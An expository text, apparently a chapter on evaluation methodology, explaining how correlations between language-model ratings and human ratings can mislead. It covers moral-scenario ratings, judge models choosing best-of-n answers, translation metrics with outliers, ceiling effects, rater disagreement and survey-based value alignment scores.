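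On these scenarios, a program can reach a correlation of 0.99 just by sorting good acts from bad. If it rates each of the 14 unethical acts −4 and each of the 16 ethical acts +4, its correlation with the human averages is 0.992, marginally higher than GPT-4o-mini's 0.991, and its mean absolute error is 1.12. If it uses −3 and +3 instead, the correlation stays the same but the error drops to 0.33, well under half of GPT-4o-mini's.

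These errors don't make GPT-4o-mini's ratings morally wrong. Many people would find −4 a better score than −2.49 for executing soldiers who are surrendering. In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. They found that 52 compared the models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as crowd ratings or expert judgments, and only ten assessed whether a verdict was reasonable regardless of whether it matched. They argue that where reasonable people disagree, there is often no single correct answer to match. This is a fair objection to treating agreement with people as proof of good moral judgment, whether agreement is measured by correlation or by error. It has less force when the claim is that a model can replace human raters, because the model then has to reproduce the human average.

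### Why two clusters produce a high correlation

The human averages for the 30 scenarios form two clusters, one around −2.7 and the other around 3.0, with nothing between −1.96 and 2.40. The distance between the clusters accounts for about 98% of the variance in these averages, and differences within the clusters account for the rest.

Suppose half of the cases are bad acts and half are good. For both the model and the people, the averages of the two clusters are a distance $d$ apart, and the scores within each cluster have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Let $\rho$ be the within-group correlation, which measures how well the model's scores follow the human ratings among the bad acts alone or the good acts alone. Each cluster's average is $d/2$ from the overall average. The distance between clusters therefore adds $d^2/4$ to the variance of each set of scores, and the same amount to their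 covariance, which gives

$$r = \frac{\rho\sigma^2 + d^2/4}{\sigma^2 + d^2/4}$$

With $\rho = 0$, $\sigma = 0.4$ and $d = 6$, r is 9/9.16, or 0.98. The model in this example has no idea which bad acts people consider worse, or which good acts they consider better. The table keeps $\sigma$ at 0.4 and varies the other two quantities:

| Distance between clusters | r if ρ = −1 | r if ρ = 0 | r if ρ = 0.5 |
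|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 6 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

With clusters 6 points apart, even a model that ordered the acts within each cluster in reverse would have a correlation of 0.97. An evaluator who saw 0.97 for one model and 0.99 for another might mistake the difference for noise.

GPT-4o-mini's within-group correlation is about 0.56 for the 14 unethical acts and −0.09 for the 16 ethical ones. Its ratings seem to partly reflect which bad acts people consider worse, but show no sign of reflecting which good acts people consider better. Replacing the odd coat score with 3.8 barely changes the correlation for the ethical acts. Because the samples are small, the rough 95% intervals are wide, from 0.04 to 0.84 for the unethical acts and from −0.56 to 0.42 for the ethical ones, so a moderate positive correlation is possible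 in both groups. Uncertainty in the human averages does little to explain the weak correlations, since each average has a standard error of only about 0.1 points.

GPT-4o-mini also gives most acts scores near the ends of the scale, which leaves it hardly any room to rate one act as worse than another. All of its scores for unethical acts lie between −3.47 and −4, and 12 of its 16 scores for ethical acts are 3.7 or higher. It might order the acts better if an evaluator asked it to compare them in pairs, but its ratings contain much less information about degrees of wrongness than you would expect from a correlation of 0.99.

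### Small changes of wording that change the meaning

Schröder and colleagues altered scenarios to change their meaning while keeping most of the words, in one case by replacing a single letter. They suspected that the models' good results depended on familiar wording. Snoswell and colleagues raise a related concern, that 66 of their 69 papers used fixed sets of cases that may have been in newer models' training data.

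On the altered scenarios, the correlations dropped to 0.46 for GPT-3.5, 0.53 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.61 for Centaur and 0.64 for Llama. The table shows some of GPT-4o-mini's largest failures, with the original scenario's rating before the arrow and the altered version's rating after it.

| Change | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release "wrongfully" → "rightfully" convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
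| Taking a shortcut in a marathon to win → running the course to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Finding a briefcase and looking for its owner → for its key | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Setting traps for stray cats → for rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

The changes moved the human averages by 2.20 points per scenario, but moved GPT-4o-mini's scores by 0.42, GPT-3.5's by 0.75, and Llama's and Centaur's by about 1.2. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the altered scenarios correlated at 0.98 with the human ratings of the original ones. Its mean absolute error, calculated from the same table, rose from 0.89 points on the original scenarios to 2.78 on the altered ones. Its largest error rose from 1.64 to 5.16, in the scenario about the rightfully convicted prisoners.

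This failure does lower the correlation. When a model gives a high score to an act people condemn, the point falls far from the line, and several such points are enough to pull r down to 0.5. But researchers could not have predicted the failure from the correlation of 0.99 on the original wording. Schröder and colleagues conclude that the models generalise from similar text rather than similar meaning, and that researchers need to validate a model against people again for every new use.

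Dillion, Liu and colleagues object that many of the altered scenarios are too strange to test anything. In one, someone rescues a tree from an injured kitten, and in another, an elderly mosquito misses an elevator. People rated the altered scenarios more confusing than the originals, with averages of 2.70 and 1.45. They also disagreed more about how to rate the altered ones. Across the four models in the later study, the absolute error was 1.08 points larger on the altered scenarios than on the originals. Adjusting for confusion reduced this difference to 0.63 points, and also adjusting for disagreement among the raters reduced it to 0.44, which was no longer statistically significant.

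This weakens the original finding but does not refute it. With only 30 pairs of scenarios, the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from −0.21 to 1.08, so the data are compatible both with no difference and with one as large as the unadjusted difference. Adjusting for disagreement may also remove part of a real failure, as Dillion, Liu and colleagues acknowledge, because people disagree most about cases that are hard to judge. And some of the worst errors concern sentences whose meaning is clear, such as one about running a marathon course in order to win.

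They also wrote 72 altered scenarios, changing who was helped or harmed, how vulnerable the victim was and whether the act was intentional. People found these nearly as clear as the originals. The models' average absolute error was only 0.08 points larger on these than on the originals, a difference that chance could explain. So at least some models can follow a change of meaning when the new scenario makes sense. But unlike the alterations by Schröder and colleagues, these were not designed to leave nearly all the words in place, so good results on them don't show that a model would detect "rightfully" where "wrongfully" would be expected.

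### Results for newer models

The same study is the best available comparison of older and newer models on these ratings. Dillion, Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 and Qwen-3-32B, a much smaller model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The scale again ran from −4 to +4. The table adds the root mean squared error in points, calculated from their reported mean squared error.

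| Model | Scenarios | r | Mean squared error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Original | 0.97 | 1.56 | 1.25 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Original | 0.97 | 1.32 | 1.15 |
| GPT-5 | Original | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Qwen-3-32B | Original | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| GPT-3.5 | Altered | 0.89 | 2.29 | 1.51 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Altered | 0.94 | 1.43 | 1.20 |
| GPT-5 | Altered | 0.95 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
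| Qwen-3-32B | Altered | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.78 |

Errors have become smaller, but the correlations on the original scenarios barely show it. GPT-3.5 and Qwen both have an r of 0.97 on those scenarios, but GPT-3.5's mean squared error is almost three times as large. Someone choosing a model by r would pick GPT-5, even though Qwen's ratings are closer to the human averages.

Dillion, Liu and colleagues also tested whether each model's ratings were too high or too low on average. Only GPT-3.5 showed a significant bias, and only on the original scenarios. The researchers suggest that newer models may show less systematic over- or underestimation. But this test can't detect an exaggerated range, because overrating good acts and underrating bad ones cancel out in the average, as they did for GPT-4o-mini in the data of Schröder and colleagues. GPT-5's average signed gap on the original scenarios is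 practically zero, so its error must come from scale and scatter. Its mean squared error is 0.90, but with an r of 0.98, scatter would account for only 0.64 of that even if both sets of ratings had a standard deviation of 4 points, the most the rating scale allows. GPT-5's scores therefore have a scale error too, though the published figures aren't enough to tell how much of the error it explains or whether the range is too wide or too narrow.

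Models can also exaggerate human preferences when they choose between options instead of giving ratings. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) used dilemmas in which a self-driving car has to hit one of two groups, and measured how much a characteristic raises the probability of being spared. Obeying the law raised it by 40 percentage points among human respondents and by 80 in most GPT-4o models. Being human rather than a pet raised it by 60 points among respondents and 90 in the models, while being young rather than old raised it by 50 points among respondents and only 20 in the models. Multiplying all the models' preferences by one number would therefore not correct them, since some are too strong and another is too weak.

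In other errors, a model ranks the options differently from people. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) describes a dilemma in which someone can hand an employee over to smugglers to save the other employees, shoot the employee, or do nothing. On a scale from 1 (not at all moral) to 7 (very moral), 60.3% of people gave doing nothing a 1, as did ChatGPT. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet gave it a 4, its highest score of the three options, whereas people on average rated handing over the employee highest. This difference would hardly affect a correlation over several hundred scenarios, but it would matter to someone who asked for advice about this dilemma.

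The models' stated confidence did not reliably indicate which ratings they got wrong. Dillion, Liu and colleagues asked the three GPT models to state their confidence in each rating on a scale from 1 to 7. GPT-5 was less confident where people disagreed more, but its confidence had practically no correlation with the size of its error (−0.02). GPT-4o-mini tended to be slightly more confident where its error was larger (0.20). Only GPT-3.5 tended to be less confident where its error was larger, and the relationship was weak (−0.21).

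## How the choice and pooling of cases shape a correlation

GPT-4o-mini's correlation on the 30 moral scenarios was 0.99 mostly because the scenarios fell into two clusters, good acts and bad acts. Evaluators get a similar effect whenever they pool groups of cases with different average scores, whether the groups are topics, prompts, AI systems or populations of raters.

### The law of total covariance

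Suppose two systems, A and B, each answer an easy question and a hard one. People and a judge model rate the four answers from 0 to 10:

| | Easy, system A | Easy, system B | Hard, system A | Hard, system B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | 8 | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Judge score | 9 | 8 | 3 | 2 |

The correlation is 0.95, but the judge prefers the worse answer to each question. It also ranks the systems in the wrong order. People give A an average of 5 and B 6, while the judge gives A 6 and B 5. The correlation is high only because people and the judge both score the answers to the easy question higher.

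The law of total covariance separates agreement about groups from agreement inside them. The covariance of two sets of scores is the average of the products $u_i v_i$ from Pearson's formula. If the cases fall into groups $g$, then

$$\text{Cov}(x, y) = \text{Cov}(\bar{x}_g, \bar{y}_g) + \text{E}\left[\text{Cov}(x, y \mid g)\right]$$

The first term is the covariance of the group averages, which is large when the groups that people rate highly also get high scores from the model. The second is the average covariance inside the groups. In the example, each question's averages are 3 points from the overall average of 5.5, so the first term is 9. The judge reverses each pair of answers, so the second term is −0.25 and the total covariance is 8.75.

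Dividing by the two standard deviations turns this into a formula for the pooled correlation:

$$r = r_B\sqrt{B_x B_y} + r_W\sqrt{(1 - B_x)(1 - B_y)}$$

$B_x$ is the share of the variance in the model's scores that lies between groups, and $B_y$ is the same share for the human ratings. $r_B$ is the correlation between group averages, and $r_W$ is the correlation within groups. In the example, $B_x$ and $B_y$ are both 0.97, so even an $r_W$ of −1 lowers $r$ by only 0.03.

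### Choosing the best of four answers

Developers often use best-of-n selection, in which a model writes several answers to the same prompt and a judge picks one. The choice depends only on how the judge scores the answers to that prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this method on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four answers from versions of Meta's Llama models, and GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Landesberg compared these scores with a quality score that came with the data and describes that score as a proxy for true quality, so agreement with it is not necessarily agreement with people.

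| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Pooled correlation | 0.47 |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.27 |
| Share of the judge's variance that lies between prompts | 74% |
| Share of the reference variance that lies between prompts | 81% |
| Pairs of answers to which the judge gave the same score | 66.5% |
| Prompts where the judge picked the best answer | 31.6% |
| Share of the possible gain that the judge captured | 21.0% |

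The last row compares the judge with random and perfect choice. If random picks have an average quality of 0.70 and perfect picks 0.80, a judge whose picks average 0.721 captures 21% of the possible gain. Random choice would find the best of four answers 25% of the time, so the judge's 31.6% is a small improvement.

By the formula above, agreement about prompts contributes about 0.41 to the pooled correlation of 0.47, and agreement about answers to the same prompt contributes about 0.06. If the within-prompt correlation were zero, so that GPT-5's scores gave no indication of which answer to a prompt was better, and nothing else changed, the pooled correlation would still be 0.41. With a perfect within-prompt correlation, it would be only 0.63.

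Adding easy cases raises the pooled figure further. The data also included a deliberately bad answer to each prompt. When Landesberg added these answers, the pooled correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and the captured gain from 21.0% to 67.2%, but GPT-5 was no better at telling the four ordinary answers apart. A developer whose system never produces such bad answers would learn little from the 0.82.

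Landesberg also tested five other judges on 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Share of possible gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The pooled correlation is higher than the within-prompt correlation for every judge. But it ranks the five judges in the right order by captured gain, while the within-prompt correlation swaps Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini. A pooled correlation can therefore help a developer choose between judges tested on the same cases, but it is a poor guide to how useful a judge will be on other cases. In a pilot with 24 prompts and four answers per prompt from a single model, GPT-4.1-mini captured only 2.2% of the possible gain despite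 a pooled correlation of 0.70 with GPT-5.2's scores, though the pilot is too small to give a reliable percentage.

### Ties and pairwise comparisons

GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. When it scored two answers differently, its ranking matched the reference 67.6% of the time. Counting ties as coin flips lowers this to 55.2%. Ties for the highest score matter most, and they occurred for 99% of prompts. Suppose four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, and the judge gives them all the same score. A developer who wants the best one has to pick at random, which gives an average quality of 0.74 instead of 0.90.

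Rescaling the scores can't break these ties. Landesberg applied a correction that could change the values of the scores but not their order. It raised the pooled correlation by about 23% on average across the five judges, but the captured gain fell by 0.3 percentage points. A developer tracking the pooled correlation would have seen a large improvement, even though the judges' choices were no better.

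Asking the judge to compare two answers directly helped more. On 7,000 pairs, using GPT-5's separate scores to pick an answer achieved 21.1% of the gain possible from always picking the better one, while using its direct comparisons achieved 61.2%. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%. On the 3,662 pairs where the separate scores tied but one answer was better according to the reference, GPT-5 nearly always chose an answer when comparing them directly and was right 78.5% of the time.

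The 7,000 pairs included 500 easy ones with a deliberately bad answer, which inflates the captured gain. The advantage of pairwise comparison also disappeared in a stricter test, where judges compared all six pairs among four answers. GPT-4.1-mini captured 12.3% of the possible gain with pairwise comparisons and 26.2% with separate scores. GPT-5 captured 68.6% with pairwise comparisons and 79.8% with separate scores. The GPT-5 test is weak evidence of the size of the difference, because it had only 40 prompts and its 79.8% is almost four times the result from the main experiment. Developers would need to test both methods on their own task.

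### From single answers to averages for whole systems

Landesberg is only partly right to limit the criticism to choices between answers to one prompt and to say that pooled correlations can be suitable for comparing whole models across many prompts. When every model answers the same prompts, an easy prompt raises all their averages equally, so agreement about which prompts are easy doesn't help to rank the models. In the example with systems A and B, the pooled correlation was 0.95, but the ranking was wrong. To rank models, evaluators should check the correlation between the models' average scores.

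Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, distinguish four ways to group the same data:

| Method | What the evaluator learns |
|---|---|
| Pool all answers | Whether high scores go with high ratings, for any reason |
| Correlate across systems for each prompt, then average | Whether the judge can rank the answers to one prompt |
| Correlate across prompts for each system, then average | Whether the judge can tell where a system does well or badly |
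| Average each system's scores, then correlate | Whether the judge can rank the systems |

One study compared 32 automatic metrics, including GPT-based judges, on six datasets and found that the way correlations were calculated changed how the metrics ranked. Pooled Pearson correlations were the best at detecting differences between metrics and gave the most consistent rankings when the researchers split the data into random halves. Correlations between system averages did worst on both tests, as expected with only 5 to 16 systems per dataset. But a consistent ranking doesn't necessarily measure the right ability, because a metric that is good at recognising easy prompts will do well in both halves of the data.

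Averaging usually raises a correlation because it removes noise. Suppose a share $b$ of the variance in both human and judge ratings comes from lasting differences between systems, and each system's average covers $n$ answers. The differences between answers then shrink by a factor of $n$, while the differences between systems remain:

$$r_n = \frac{b\,r_B + (1-b)\,r_W/n}{b + (1-b)/n}$$

Here $r_B$ is the correlation between the systems' long-run averages. If $b$ is 0.04, $r_B$ is 0.8 and $r_W$ is 0.3, the correlation is 0.32 for single answers and 0.60 for averages of 37 answers. Averaging doesn't help if people and the judge disagree about the systems. If $r_B$ were 0.1 and the other values stayed the same, averaging would lower the correlation from 0.29 to 0.18.

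Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, collected ratings of 25 models' answers from 151 people and from a panel of three judge models. The people rated 300 answers on five traits and agreed only modestly about single answers, with intraclass correlations from 0.18 to 0.43. Contreras then averaged the ratings for each model, typically over 37 human ratings, and compared the averages with those of the judges:

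| Trait | Correlation between human and judge averages (95% interval) | Reliability of the human averages |
|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | 0.63 (0.18 to 0.84) | 0.62 |
| Responsiveness | 0.59 (0.06 to 0.86) | 0.47 |
| Boldness | 0.55 (0.25 to 0.77) | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.53 (0.11 to 0.82) | 0.31 |
| Deference | 0.25 (−0.21 to 0.59) | 0.31 |

Reliability is the expected correlation between these human averages and another set collected in the same way. With 37 ratings per model, reliabilities of 0.31 to 0.62 imply that lasting differences between models account for only about 1% to 4% of the variance in single ratings, so the differences are visible only after averaging. But the correlations in the table are based on 25 averages, so their intervals are wide, and they don't show how far a developer can trust the judges' rating of one answer.

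They don't show that judges can replace people either, even for comparing models. Contreras also asked the models to describe their own behaviour. For responsiveness, these self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. A researcher who used only the judges would have concluded that models describe their own responsiveness fairly well. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.04), and Contreras treats it as suggestive.

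### How one bad system can inflate a correlation

Correlations between system averages are especially sensitive to outliers, because there are so few points. Suppose a metric's scores have no relation to the human ratings for all but one of $n$ systems. The last system is far worse than the others, and both the metric and the people put it $d$ points below them. If the other systems' scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ on both measures, the law of total covariance gives

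$$r = \frac{d^2}{d^2 + n\sigma^2}$$

When one of ten systems is bad and its distance $d$ from the others is five standard deviations, r is 0.71. When $d$ is ten standard deviations, r is 0.91, even though the metric can only distinguish the bad system from the other nine.

*Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) found this problem in machine translation. WMT, the field's annual conference, had people rate competing systems' translations, then ranked automatic metrics by how well their scores correlated with the systems' average human ratings. Mathur and colleagues reanalysed the 2019 results, which usually covered 10 to 15 systems per language pair.

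To find outliers, they subtracted the median human rating from each system's human rating and divided the result by 1.483 times the median absolute difference. They removed any system whose result was above 2.5 or below −2.5. Medians work better here than the mean and standard deviation, which outliers would distort. They used only human ratings because a system can lie far from the line relating metric scores to human ratings when the metric has scored it wrongly, and removing that system would hide the metric's error.

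The table shows some of the results. BLEU counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human translation. YiSi-1 compares the two by meaning, and YiSi-2 compares the translation with the original text.

| Languages | Metric | Outliers removed | r with all systems | r without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | YiSi-2 | 2 of 22 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| English to German | BLEU | 2 of 22 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
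| English to German | YiSi-1 | 2 of 22 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| English to Kazakh | BLEU | 2 of 11 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Gujarati to English | BLEU | 1 of 11 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| English to Russian | YiSi-2 | 1 of 12 | −0.77 | 0.13 |

For English to German, the outliers hid the difference between BLEU and YiSi-1 and made YiSi-2 look good even though it couldn't rank the other 20 systems at all. In the last two rows, the metric scored a bad system too highly, so removing that outlier raised the correlation. Mathur and colleagues recommend removing outliers before calculating r, but warn against reporting only the resulting correlation. Failing to identify the worst system is a serious error, and the correlation without outliers doesn't reflect it. Evaluators should therefore report the correlations with and without outliers, ideally with a plot.

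Mathur and colleagues also compared BLEU scores with human ratings for pairs of systems, since researchers mostly use metrics to decide whether a new system is better than an old one. Differences of 1 to 2 BLEU points, typical of published papers, corresponded to a real improvement in human ratings only about half the time.

WMT has since varied its methods. According to Gao and colleagues, it grouped scores in three different ways when it compared metrics on single segments of text in 2022, but in only one way in each of 2021 and 2023. They also cite Deutsch and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that evaluators should count ties in detailed translation ratings, because two translations with the same rating may really be equally good. The traditional Kendall correlation can't handle these ties properly.

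### Low correlations when nearly all scores are high

A correlation can also be low when the errors are small, as it was for the five cases that people rated between 5.0 and 5.4. A common cause is a ceiling effect, where nearly all scores are at the top of the scale. Suppose two people rate the same ten answers out of 5, and each gives nine 5s and one 4. If they give the 4 to different answers, the correlation between their ratings is −0.11.

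Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, tested how AI models handle unclear or flawed instructions from managers. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge the answers and compared its scores with those of 16 practising managers on ten scenarios, using a scale from 1 to 5:

| What the raters scored | Spearman's correlation | Judge's average | Human average | Gap |
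|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the justification | 0.915 | 3.30 | 4.45 | 1.15 |
| Adherence to constraints | 0.898 | 3.20 | 4.66 | 1.46 |
| Agreement with the decision | 0.700 | 3.50 | 4.59 | 1.09 |
| Actionability | 0.530 | 4.10 | 4.61 | 0.51 |

Actionability, or how easily a manager could put the advice into practice, has the lowest correlation but also the smallest gap between the averages. Someone who relied on correlation would trust the judge least on this dimension. Adherence to constraints has a correlation of almost 0.9, but the judge's scores are about a point and a half too low.

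Ozturk Birim and colleagues attribute the low correlation for actionability to scores near the ceiling, which is plausible but not certain. The human averages are close to 5 in all four rows, so the explanation depends on the judge's scores also being high, which is true only for actionability. With only ten scenarios, chance could also account for much of the difference. The rough 95% interval for the correlation of 0.53 runs from −0.15 to 0.87, which overlaps with the interval for 0.898, which starts at 0.62.

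The managers' own ratings are a clearer example of a low correlation. Across all four dimensions, the average Spearman correlation between two managers was only 0.158. But their ratings averaged 4.58, so at least 79% of them must have been 4 or 5.

The judge had a correlation of 0.715 with the average of the 16 managers' ratings. Ozturk Birim and colleagues compare this with 0.158 and conclude that the judge matches the experts' collective opinion better than the experts match one another. The comparison favours the judge, because an average of 16 ratings is much less noisy than one person's rating. If two managers typically correlate at 0.158, another manager would correlate at about 0.34 with the average of the 16. The judge's correlation is still higher, but by less than the paper's comparison suggests.

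### Cases on which people disagree

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, took three published tests of judge models in software engineering, grouped the cases by how much the human raters agreed, and compared judges with people inside each group. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. The tests included human ratings of 1,163 code summaries, 400 descriptions of code changes and 124 pieces of code.

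They first treated the judge as one more rater and compared its average agreement with individual people with the agreement between pairs of people:

| What the raters scored | Judge | Two people | Judge and one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of code summaries, Java | GPT-4-turbo | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Content of code summaries, Python | GPT-4-turbo | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| How well a description says what changed | GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
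| How well a description says why | GPT-4 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Readability of code | Mistral Large | 0.18 | 0.11 |

People agreed with each other more than with the judge in all nine comparisons, including four not shown here, though the readability difference could be due to chance. The judges in the table were the best in the original tests. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better.

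The overall figures hide large differences between cases. Six raters scored how well each description explains why the code changed, and their overall alpha was 0.69. Alpha was only 0.40 on the half of the descriptions where their ratings differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. On these disputed cases, GPT-4 had an alpha of 0.63 with the median human rating, so it seemed to do better than people.

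Most of this lead came from using the median, which is less noisy than a single rating. When He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the other five, alpha was 0.57, and GPT-4's lead was no longer statistically significant. When they compared GPT-4 with individual people instead of the median, it kept a small but significant lead of 0.07.

Selecting disputed cases also puts people at a disadvantage. Picking cases where three raters disagree guarantees that their agreement will be low, but the judge's scores play no part in the selection. On the code summaries where all three raters gave different scores for content, GPT-4-turbo had an alpha of 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, while human agreement was close to zero. Then He and colleagues put one human rater in the judge's place and used only the other two to select disputed summaries. This person's alpha exceeded that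 of the other two by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, while GPT-4-turbo's exceeded it by 0.26 and 0.30 under the same conditions. The way the evaluators chose the cases is therefore enough to explain GPT-4-turbo's apparent superiority.

Agreement scores can be low even when an evaluator chooses only undisputed cases. All six raters gave 85 of the descriptions identical scores for how well they explained why the code changed. The three newer models had alphas of only −0.03 to 0.30 on these descriptions, which should be the clearest cases. He and colleagues attribute this to skewed scores, the same lack of variation that produces a ceiling effect. To find out whether the models made large errors on these descriptions, an evaluator would have to check how many points separated the models' scores from the raters' scores.

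## Value surveys and simulated respondents: average fit and subgroup error

In a survey of values, disagreement among respondents is part of what evaluators want to measure, whereas disagreement among people rating the same answer mostly makes the reference rating less certain. If 60% of a country's adults support a policy, a model that always supports it agrees with the majority but does not represent the other 40%.

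Evaluators usually start from an existing survey, such as the World Values Survey (WVS), which has asked people around the world about religion, family, politics and morals since 1981. They put its questions to a model, often many times, and calculate how similar the model's answers are to those from a given country. Other researchers use silicon sampling, in which the model imitates individual people. They describe a person, such as a 61-year-old woman from Florida with a bachelor's degree, ask the model how she would answer, and repeat this for many profiles to produce a simulated poll.

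### Value polarity and a constant 20-point error

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested whether models that handle a language well also reflect the values of its speakers. They reduced each survey question to a position for or against a topic and defined the topic's "value polarity" as the share of people in favour. To get the same figure for a model, they asked it in Danish, Dutch, English or Portuguese to imagine surveying a few random people. They then had GPT-3.5 label each imagined reply as for, against or neither. Their alignment score is the Spearman correlation between the model's polarities and a population's. They used Pearson's r to compare countries with each other.

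Suppose a model is 20 points too favourable on every topic:

| Topic | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in favour | 10% | 25% | 40% | 60% | 75% |
| Model's replies in favour | 30% | 45% | 60% | 80% | 95% |

Both correlations are exactly 1, but the mean absolute error is 20 points, and on topic C the model turns a minority into a majority. A correlation of polarities would reveal a model that puts the topics in a different order, for example by favouring topic A over topic D, but not one that is too permissive or too strict about everything. Value polarity also doesn't measure how strongly people feel, since "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree" both count as in favour.

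A high correlation with the right country may be weak evidence that a model reflects that country's values in particular. Rystrøm and colleagues found that the value polarities of most pairs of countries correlate between 0.7 and 0.95, so a model that gave American answers in Danish could still correlate well with Danes. They therefore also checked whether each model was closer to the United States than to the countries where people speak the language it was answering in.

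A low correlation can come from noise as well as from different values. When Rystrøm and colleagues resampled the human survey answers, the two sets of polarities correlated at 0.66 to 0.84, depending on the country. Repeated answers from the same model agreed less than that. A model's consistency predicted its alignment score better than its language skills did.

### Squared difference, divergence and the structure of answers

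*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) put 143 World Values Survey (WVS) questions to four small open models and compared their answers with those of people in six countries, using three measures. One of these, the mean squared difference, compares the model's average answers with the human averages after rescaling every answer to 0–1, so an offset between the two increases it.

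But this measure uses only averages. If half of a country answers 1 on a ten-point scale and the other half answers 9, a model that always answers 5 has a squared difference of zero. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares whole distributions instead. If shares $p_k$ and $q_k$ of the two distributions fall on answer $k$, it is

$$D = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

It is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

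Libovický's third measure compares how answers to different questions are related in people and in a model. People who want religion to play a larger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. A model could match the percentages for both questions but link the two answers far too strongly, or not at all. Libovický correlated every pair of questions across human respondents, did the same across repeated runs of a model, and measured the distance between the two tables of correlations. The overall strength of the correlations in a table also shows how rigidly the answers are tied to each other.

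These are some of the results for the United States. "Reasoning first" means that the model explained its view before giving a number.

| Model and prompt | Squared difference | Divergence | Distance between correlation tables | Strength of correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, reasoning first | 0.022 | 0.26 | 1.62 | 2.80 |
| Mistral, number only | 0.041 | 0.77 | 1.17 | 1.77 |
| Llama 3, reasoning first | 0.059 | 1.47 | 1.29 | 1.70 |
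| Qwen 2.5, number only | 0.074 | 1.27 | 2.13 | 3.33 |
| EuroLLM, reasoning first | 0.125 | 0.97 | 1.74 | 2.97 |
| Human populations | 0.009–0.069 | 0.07–0.44 | 0.64–0.95 | about 1.66 |

The last row gives the range between pairs of countries for the first three measures. By squared difference, Mistral with reasoning is about as close to Americans as one Western country is to another. But its correlation table is much further from the American one than any two countries' tables are from each other. In a given run, its position on one question almost determines its positions on the others.

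The American results don't show a general trade-off between average fit and structure, although Libovický calls it a paradox that the best average fit often comes with the worst structure. Mistral without reasoning has the second-best average fit in the table and the smallest structural distance, while EuroLLM does badly on both. It's safer to conclude that evaluators can infer almost nothing about structure from average fit. The two measures of average fit, squared difference and divergence, also correlate only weakly for some models, at 0.28 for Llama 3 compared with 0.83 for Mistral.

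How a model produces its answers matters as much as the choice of measure. When Libovický had Mistral always pick the most probable next word instead of drawing words at random, its squared difference rose from 0.022 to 0.188, which is larger than the difference between Germany and Iran. The estimates of the squared difference became stable only after about 100 random runs, but most earlier studies had used ten or fewer.

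### Alignment scores across Europe

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten commercial models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey, which covered 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. They asked each model every question 20 times and kept its most frequent answer. For a person who answers $a_p$, a model that answers $a_m$ and a question with $R$ options, the alignment is

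$$A = 1 - \frac{|a_p - a_m|}{R}$$

The score is this value averaged over the questions and then over people. It is an inverted mean absolute error, so offsets lower it. The ten models scored between 0.581 and 0.745, with Claude Opus 4.7 at the top and GPT-5.5 near the bottom.

This score rewards answers in the middle, a weakness that correlation doesn't have. If a population's answers are spread evenly over five options, a model that always answers 3 scores 0.76, and one that always answers 1 scores 0.60. That difference is about as large as the one between the best and worst of the ten models. Wightman and colleagues report that the two highest-scoring models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, tend to choose the midpoint, so their lead doesn't necessarily mean that they share the values of more Europeans.

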